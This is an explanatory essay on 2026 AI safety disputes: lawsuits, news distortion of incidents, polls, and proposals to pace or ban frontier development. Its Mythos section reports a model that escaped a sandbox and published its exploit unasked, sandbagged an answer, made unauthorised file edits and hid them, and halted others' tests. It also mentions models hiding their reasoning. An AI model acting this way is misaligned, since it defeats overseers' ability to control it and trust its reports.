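Four nonprofit groups had already asked a court to impose a halt. On 12 November the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, the groups want the companies to stop training and deploying next-generation models until the companies prove that humans can control the technology. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new AI models* reports that the suit would not force them to shut down existing products.

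Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment. The groups also say they have had to spend their own resources responding to almost daily AI crises. They probably include this claim because the unfair business practices law requires private plaintiffs to show a loss of their own.

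Much of the groups' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint cites warnings by Amodei and by Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, along with incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The groups conclude that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

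The companies' statements make it hard for them to call the danger imaginary. But a warning about future models doesn't show that a company is breaking California law today. A judge would also have to decide what counts as proof of control when researchers have no agreed test. The case might discourage candour too, because plaintiffs can quote the faults a developer admits in a system card and have much less to use against a developer that publishes nothing.

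Phil Aronyanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants government inspectors with the power to stop prohibited work, as well as limits on public release. His demand addresses Anthropic's point about internal models, since a rule that applied only at release would not cover a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. In October eight other states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can align them with human values. An OpenAI spokesman said the company would work with the states on rules that apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit partly meets this objection by naming five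 developers, though a California court has little power over Chinese developers. For that reason, the Irreplaceable Education Fund wants the United States to negotiate an agreement with China.

Some proposals in Congress go further than the lawsuits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 20-year prison terms for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Anthropic has proposed a much narrower bill that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, which might exclude an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. After Mills's report, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. The day before the report appeared, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a common framework for AI risks, with shared approaches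 to testing and independent oversight of advanced models.

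## How the news tells these stories and what the public thinks

Very few people read system cards, so most of what the public learns about these decisions comes from the news. An article may summarize a developer's 244-page report in 600 words, and many people see only the headline. When GPT-2 was covered this way, "we are not sure" became "too dangerous to release". In three other cases the original text is also public, so anyone can compare it with the news coverage.

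### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech described in *Deal or No Deal?* how they had taught chatbots to bargain. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each player, and neither could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers collected thousands of these negotiations between people and trained a model to imitate them. They then had the model practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won.

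That reward did not require the bots to use ordinary English. When both copies learned at the same time, they drifted into repetitive strings of words, and in one exchange a bot wrote "to me" again and again. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that repetition could be a way of counting, so that a word said five times meant five items. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let only one copy learn while the other kept imitating human negotiators. The paper mentions the problem briefly, and its conclusion lists making the bots' language more varied "without diverging from human language" as future work.

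At the end of July, The Independent ran a headline saying that Facebook had shut down its robots after they started talking to each other in their own language. Other outlets reported that the engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Batra objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. If it were, he pointed out, researchers would be shutting down an AI every time they stopped a program.

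The reports were right that the bots had stopped using normal English and that the researchers had put an end to it, but wrong about why. The researchers changed the experiment because the bots had become useless for talking to people, not out of fear, as the headlines suggested. The fear version resembles *Colossus*, in which two computers invent a language that their builders can't follow.

The headlines obscured a real issue in the experiment. If developers reward agents only for results, the agents may start writing in ways people can't read, which would remove one means of supervising them. The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 had a similar worry about models that hide their reasoning.

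### The Mythos email

The best-known story about Claude Mythos Preview is that it broke out of its sandbox and emailed a researcher who was eating a sandwich in a park. Anthropic reported this in the system card, under a label that includes the words "requested sandbox escape". A simulated user had told an early version of the model, which had access to a secured computer, to try to get out and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

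| What the model did | Had anyone asked for it? |
|---|---|
| Got out of the secured computer | Yes |
| Built an exploit that gave it broad internet access, on a system meant to reach only a few services | Not in so many words, though it needed some way to send the message |
| Emailed the researcher | Yes |
| Posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites | No |

The reports should have led with the model's last action. It published a method for breaking a security barrier, apparently to demonstrate its success, although nobody had told it to publish anything.

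Several accounts instead described the email as unrequested. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote in its newsletter that the model had escaped, reached the internet and emailed the researcher "all unprompted". Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, called the email "unsolicited". The mistake probably comes from Anthropic's footnote saying that the researcher learned of the escape from "an unexpected email". He didn't expect it, but the simulated user had asked for it. Scorah and Petras argued that labour unions and watchdog groups should have a say in how Anthropic handled the model, which doesn't depend on who prompted the email. The institute's error matters more because it makes the model look as if it had decided to escape.

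The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* described the model as bragging to the researcher about its escape. "Bragging" is a fair word for the public posts, but the article used it for the message the model had been told to send.

The Turkish newspaper Sözcü embellished the story most. Its article *Yapay zeka kaçtı* ("The AI escaped") quoted the email as saying "I got out!", which does not appear in Anthropic's account of the test. It also claimed that the model had escaped by finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD within seconds. Anthropic found that flaw in a separate project, by running the model about a thousand times.

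A news story can include a vivid detail and still report the facts. Landymore, in *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, mentioned the sandwich directly under the headline but also explained that a simulated user had given the instruction and that the model had added the posts on its own. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists the system card alongside the news stories, so readers can check one against the other.

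Most retellings also left out a second footnote, which changes what "escaped" means. The sandbox was a computer that the model operated remotely, while the model itself ran on a different system, where Anthropic kept the weights under stronger protection. A rough comparison is an office worker who controls a locked-down machine over the network and finds a way to browse the web from it without leaving their desk. Anthropic wrote that the model had not shown it could reach any of the company's internal systems or its own weights, which it would need to run independently of the company.

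The same pages of the system card describe more worrying incidents that are less memorable than the email. In one, an early version came across the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then worked on the question anyway and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. In another, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history. In a third, a researcher asked it to stop one test, and it stopped everyone's tests despite warnings to be careful.

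Cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. The company was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. But it admitted that it hadn't known how much risk these early versions posed when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred. Readers who know only the sandwich story haven't heard this admission, which bears directly on whether a developer can judge its own model.

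### The Axios report and its headlines

The exaggeration of the November 2026 Axios report began with Axios' own headline. Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some insiders thought the problem was fixable. The headline on Axios' page called the models "too powerful to ever release", and the word "ever" contradicts the view of those insiders. The version that Axios supplied to search engines and social media was milder, saying that employees "fear" the models are "too unsafe to release".

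Other outlets that retold the story within hours include Raw Story (*Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'*, 2026), TMZ (*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release*), IBTimes UK (*AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*), Tom's Hardware (*Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*) and Daily Sabah (*Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*).

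| Outlet | How the headline put it | How it compares with Mills's text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Story | "Horror spreads" and staff are "secretly terrified" | The horror is that of politicians and activists who read the report |
| TMZ | Staff worry that models are becoming too powerful "to ever release" | Repeats Axios' "ever" |
| IBTimes UK | Staff "reportedly warn" that the models are too dangerous | Unnamed sources described an internal debate to a reporter |
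| Tom's Hardware | Staff are "alarmed", and a line below asks whether this is the beginning of Skynet | Mills's sources described models that cheat and hide their reasoning |
| Daily Sabah | The companies "face safety concerns" | Close to the text, and the article keeps the split among insiders |

(Skynet is the military computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.)

Raw Story put the words "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, as though an employee had said them, but in the article they come from a social media post by The Tennessee Holler, a progressive news outlet.

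The articles were mostly more careful than their headlines, but some also changed the meaning of what they reported. Mills reported that models were showing less of their work, and TMZ wrote that this made it "impossible to know" what the AI was thinking. TMZ also concluded that "industry leaders are seriously concerned", one paragraph after reporting that employees found some top executives out of touch with the risks. Mills noted that some leaders have voiced concern in public, but the news in her report was that their staff doubted them.

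The newsrooms behind these headlines had all read the same article, and they added mainly reaction and background. A reader who saw five of the headlines in a day might have thought that five newsrooms had confirmed the story. The background can still be valuable. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) reported that neither company had announced an end to public releases. It also described an 18 November post in which OpenAI said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour while a model is still in training.

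Infobae also described one letter more precisely than other outlets did. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier". The television station KEYT reported that they had urged the US government to regulate AI in order to rein in Big Tech and slow the pace. According to Infobae, they asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

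### Jacob Coxon and the communications firm

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people expressed more fear in private than to the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

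This headline accurately reflected what Coxon had written, but he was making two claims, one about what AI might do and another about what his colleagues believed. His resignation is some evidence that he was sincere, but very little evidence of what AI might do by the end of the decade. KEYT called Coxon "relatively junior" and explained that his post gained attention after Hubinger, who was more senior, backed it. Fortune (2026) pointed to the July letter as a sign that such concerns were growing. Hubinger's reply and the letter make it credible that fear of losing control was common among researchers, though the letter's signatories had not endorsed Coxon's forecast.

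Television interviews followed. In one, reported in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon said the development of AI didn't look very different from *Terminator* or other science fiction films. A comparison like that helps viewers picture the danger quickly, but it also gives sceptics a reason to dismiss the warning as fiction.

The dispute over who had helped Coxon came from an investigation by Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication focused on Silicon Valley, which Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises. Pirate Wires reported that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm, had worked with Coxon on media appearances. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after he resigned.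 Bret Baier of Fox News asked him in an interview whether any outside group had been involved in his campaign, and he answered "Not at all", according to Pirate Wires. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to the publication's questions, and the firm does not publicly list him as a client.

If the email is genuine, the firm was at least offering his name to broadcasters within a day of the resignation. The email doesn't show whether the firm had planned the announcement with him or stepped in after the post spread. His answer to Baier is the more serious problem because, if Pirate Wires is right, it was misleading, and Coxon was asking the public to take his word for what colleagues had told him in private. For now the allegation rests on one publication's reporting, part of it from unnamed sources.

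According to Pirate Wires, the firm's other clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics who has criticised the focus on extinction. That makes it harder to describe DEY. as working for a single cause. Professional help with the press is also common, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in an embargoed email. Asianet Newsable noted that the investigation did not challenge Coxon's claims about AI, and whether those claims are true does not depend on who booked the interviews.

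### What coverage does to readers

Studies of AI news suggest that companies determine much of what gets covered. Researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford examined 760 articles from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to a company's product, announcement or initiative. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, about twice the share from universities. The sample is old and covers one country, but the stories about Mythos fit the pattern. Almost every fact in them came from a document Anthropic wrote about its own model.

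Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that alarming coverage does not crowd out other worries. Emma Hoes summarized this cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further and argued that people should generally disbelieve claims that one worry distracts from another. It also objected to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" and suggested that any bias she had ran against the side her result helped. That is a reason to trust the result somewhat more, but one set of experiments on AI is not enough to establish a general rule about worry.

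The participants in those experiments read only headlines, as many people do with the news, and that was enough to shift their opinions. A careful article may therefore not undo the effect of the word "ever" in its headline, because many people who see the headline will not read the article.

Raising concern is also easier than getting people to act on it. In a preprint, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate compounding growth (something that doubles every four months is eight times as large after a year). They also suggest that extinction has no obvious connection to people's daily lives, whereas a lost job or a child attached to a chatbot does. They report that concern rose when messages dealt with nearer harms such as these, and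 that their own message tests supported this.

Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to influence public opinion or policy, so they have practical experience and also a stake in the answer. Their finding is compatible with that of Hoes and Gilardi, since a person can worry more about catastrophe after reading a headline and still do nothing about it. It leaves campaigners who fear a model that nobody can control with an awkward choice, because a message about unemployment may move people most, but supporters recruited that way may not back a policy designed to prevent loss of control.

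### Polls on slowing or pausing AI

Polls in the United States usually find that most people favor caution, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2026, Scorah and Petras cited a recent poll in which 8 in 10 Americans wanted human control to take priority over speed of development. Gallup surveyed just over 3,100 adults in the spring of 2025 and found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules.

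Both questions set something almost everybody values against speed, which few people outside the industry need for its own sake. Respondents might answer differently if they had to weigh safety rules against a delayed cancer drug or against China taking the lead. The 80% is good evidence that people reject haste as a goal, but legislators can learn much less from it about what people would give up to avoid haste.

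Support falls when the question names a specific measure. In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the polling company YouGov tried several wordings and found 58–61% in favour of a pause and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Its poll included a neutral answer, which 20% chose. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about two points either way, so most of the gap must come from how the pollsters chose their respondents and asked the question. Some people who "support" a pause evidently have no firm view and will choose a neutral answer if offered one.

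Poll figures that combine different answers can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept development under certain conditions with people who want a permanent ban. Proof that a system was safe and controllable would satisfy only the first group.

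These surveys all predate the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and opinion may have hardened since. They also don't cover whether companies should keep their strongest models in-house, which employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November. Answers would probably depend on how a pollster described that policy. Most people would probably agree that companies should hold back AI models that are too dangerous to release, but many of them would probably object to a company keeping the world's most powerful AI for its own use.

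## The camps and what each one wants

The same people and organisations appear in most of these disputes. Some developers want to restrict their strongest models and slow development, while campaigners and a few legislators want to stop it. The Trump administration and the chip maker Nvidia put speed first. Others doubt the danger, the companies' motives, or both. The groups overlap, because someone can believe the danger is real and still distrust the companies that warn about it.

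### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later had more than 1,300.

The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then accelerate until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems, and society might need to slow it down to gain time. But every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated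 AI development. These might include a way to check, without seeing the code, how much computing power a data centre uses for training, or a treaty on who can order a slowdown.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi considers it one of the letter's strengths that people could sign without wanting a slowdown now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some signatories' strong reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new institutions won't become excessive. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders take rapid acceleration seriously, but much weaker evidence that they would support any particular limit.

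Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. In that situation, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. A promise to slow down would do little because each side gains by breaking it, and only a penalty would help.

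If a disaster would hurt the company that wins the race as badly as everyone else, each company may prefer to slow down as long as its rivals do too. It then needs only reliable evidence that they are slowing down, which outside inspectors could provide without a new law.

### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and then went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He recalls that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack networks, so researchers now have dangerous behaviour to study, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

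He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Last, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips away from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

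On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, not only before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. The law would also require embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before making its models more capable.

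The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build its successor. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of its next model's training by six weeks, until January.

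If each generation of models must wait before helping to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows at most 26. Anthropic's own rule adds at most two weeks to each generation, which would matter much more if AI shortened the rest of the work to a few days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers even the 90-day wait too short. He said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

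Amodei's position assumes that careful developers can make AI safe and that a careful company in the lead will make its rivals more careful too. He calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) while also encouraging them to be careful.

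Anthropic has a financial interest in the outcome. It sold shares to the public in November, and a rule that binds every developer would keep it from losing customers because of its own caution. Anthropic also wrote in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Companies include such statements to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of bad faith, but it is somewhat at odds with the essays.

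Anthropic's lobbying is more embarrassing for the company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked the November essay but pointed out that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company backs it. Punto Informatico expects such a law to have better chances in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, though President Trump could veto it.

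Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has taken a similar position in less detail. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that he said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. In September he agreed with Amodei's essay and promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI. Six METR researchers have been working with Anthropic on these terms since mid-October. According to thezvi, neither company gives evaluators quite the same access as an employee, because both want to protect their trade secrets. If evaluators can't see how a company trains its models, rivals will find it harder to trust that the company is holding back.

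### Pachocki's common limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a numerical measure for deciding when to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To calculate log-perplexity, researchers give the model text it did not see in training. For each token, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, then average the results. A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity would be 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

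The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises what OpenAI observed as its scores fell. The middle column gives each score as perplexity.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
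| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, though Pachocki expects major new abilities |

Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki concludes that the next improvement could bring abilities that OpenAI isn't testing for. He also thinks that, as soon as 2027, AI could start producing basic advances in training faster than researchers can improve their monitoring. He therefore wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and states "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity'* (2026). This might include a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

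Pachocki has not settled exactly what developers must achieve, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of it. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements but has not specified which ones.

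Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 200. The model that divides the passage into 250 tokens averages 0.80 per token, so it appears better than the one that divides it into 200 tokens and averages 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes instead. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test text and tokens.

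OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its scores, which is some evidence that Pachocki means what he wrote. A fixed limit would also stop the leading company first and let the others catch up, whereas Amodei's waiting period would delay everyone equally and keep them in the same order. But OpenAI gives up little by proposing a limit that nobody has agreed to. The proposal would look much worse if OpenAI trained well past 0.68 without better monitoring, or if a dangerous new ability appeared with no change in the score.

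### Those who want development stopped

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general models until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is more pessimistic. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, stated their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

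Developers train models without designing what goes on inside them, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a developer can't choose exactly what a model ends up pursuing. They think a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would pursue them at humanity's expense, and that people would be unable to stop it or try again. Amodei expects the faults of today's models to teach researchers how to make later ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt those lessons will still hold once a system can overpower everyone, because researchers can't safely test that case.

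This makes their position hard to refute before superintelligence is built. Good behaviour by weaker models is little evidence against it, and the decisive evidence would be a superintelligence that people had kept under control. Their position would still be undermined well before then if researchers found a reliable way to read a model's goals that kept working as models improved. Yudkowsky has also staked his reputation on this danger for over two decades, and MIRI depends on donors who share his fear.

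Support for stopping extends well beyond these groups. In 2025, 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

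MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that a court could dissolve a company that broke the proposed law. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

A prosecutor might argue that the bill's definition covers some models already on sale. According to a summary of the bill cited by MeriTalk, the definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might count as artificial general intelligence.

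Sanders and Casar believe that companies which admit they may lose control of a technology should not continue to develop it. The next presidential election also matters to them. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as a sign of how progressive Democrats are approaching AI before the 2028 campaign, and gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. The bill also has supporters who do not hold elected office. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he thought superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". A ban would embarrass its supporters if American companies obeyed it and somebody else built the system anyway, so the bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries.

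Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be made safe. thezvi wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included every country. Such a pause would address his first objection but not the other two, so his reply would show how much of his disagreement with Sanders is about China.

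### Those who put speed first

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for small competitors. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists do better when new companies can launch products without asking permission.

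Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that safe development happens in the open: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." The Hugging Face attack supports his argument on one point, since it shows that a model can do harm while being developed in secret. But Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so a slower pace would reduce its sales, as would the export controls that Amodei supports.

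President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump assumes that the first country to develop the most powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage, and that a slowdown would give China the chance to be first. But Chinese models measurably lag behind American ones, so the United States has room for a short delay, though not for a long pause. A serious accident with an American model would be a bigger problem for Trump's argument, because the United States would have been harmed without any rival being involved.

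Chinese state media also attacked the proposal, with Global Times calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A slowdown can't give each country an advantage over the other, but Amodei also proposed tighter chip controls, which gave Beijing a reason to object even if it wanted a slower pace.

### Those who doubt the danger or the motives

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a detailed alternative to fears of superintelligence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades. Even if a better model arrives suddenly, hospitals, banks and factories still have to test it, change how they work and train their staff. They expect this delay to give institutions time to adapt. They would rather make society more resilient, for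 example by strengthening computer security, than restrict AI to a few companies, which they worry would concentrate power.

Slow adoption offers less protection when the danger arises inside the developer's own network. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need customers to adopt them first. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out with ordinary security work, which is the sort of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If AI did great damage or transformed an entire industry within months, that would be strong evidence against their view. They also have a professional stake in scepticism, having written a book called *AI Snake Oil*.

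Gary Marcus, who criticised the Mythos announcement, argues in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025) that human-level AI is achievable, but that large language models won't get there because their recurring faults are inherent. He was right that predictions of human-level AI by the end of 2025 would fail. The advances of 2026 in mathematics and hacking make the models harder to dismiss as weak, but a model that solves hard problems can still be unreliable, and that unreliability is itself dangerous.

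The AI Now Institute is mainly concerned with the power that a few companies hold over everyone else. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing essays by technology executives, makes a similar case. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, and he would take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

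Critics of this kind gain attention and influence when the public distrusts the companies. Their suspicion is also hard to disprove, because they can interpret any sacrifice a company makes as good marketing. It is fair to ask them, too, what would change their minds. Bullock says he would regard Anthropic as a basically good actor again if it put real resources behind a strong federal bill.

### Shared measures and changed positions

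People from opposite camps sometimes support the same measure for incompatible reasons. Amodei wants export controls on chips so that democracies can slow down without losing their lead. Sanders and Casar would use them to keep anyone abroad from building superintelligence, and they want to stop the American companies too.

Opponents of Amodei's plan also agree that it risks regulatory capture. The conservative site Hot Air, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), describes the plan as regulation that would leave Anthropic's allies in control of the industry. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's development, fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Appointing auditors whom the companies neither choose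 nor pay would partly answer Hot Air's objection, but it would not make a model's danger easier to predict.

Sanders has cited the July letter in support of his ban, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). He quoted its warning about losing control, although its signatories had asked only for the means to slow down.

Others besides Amodei have changed position. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of spreading fear, defended the government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, arguing that the model was dangerous. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. In September 2026 he answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he then added that research was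 unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse but let companies keep building the systems that the 2023 letter had asked them to stop training.
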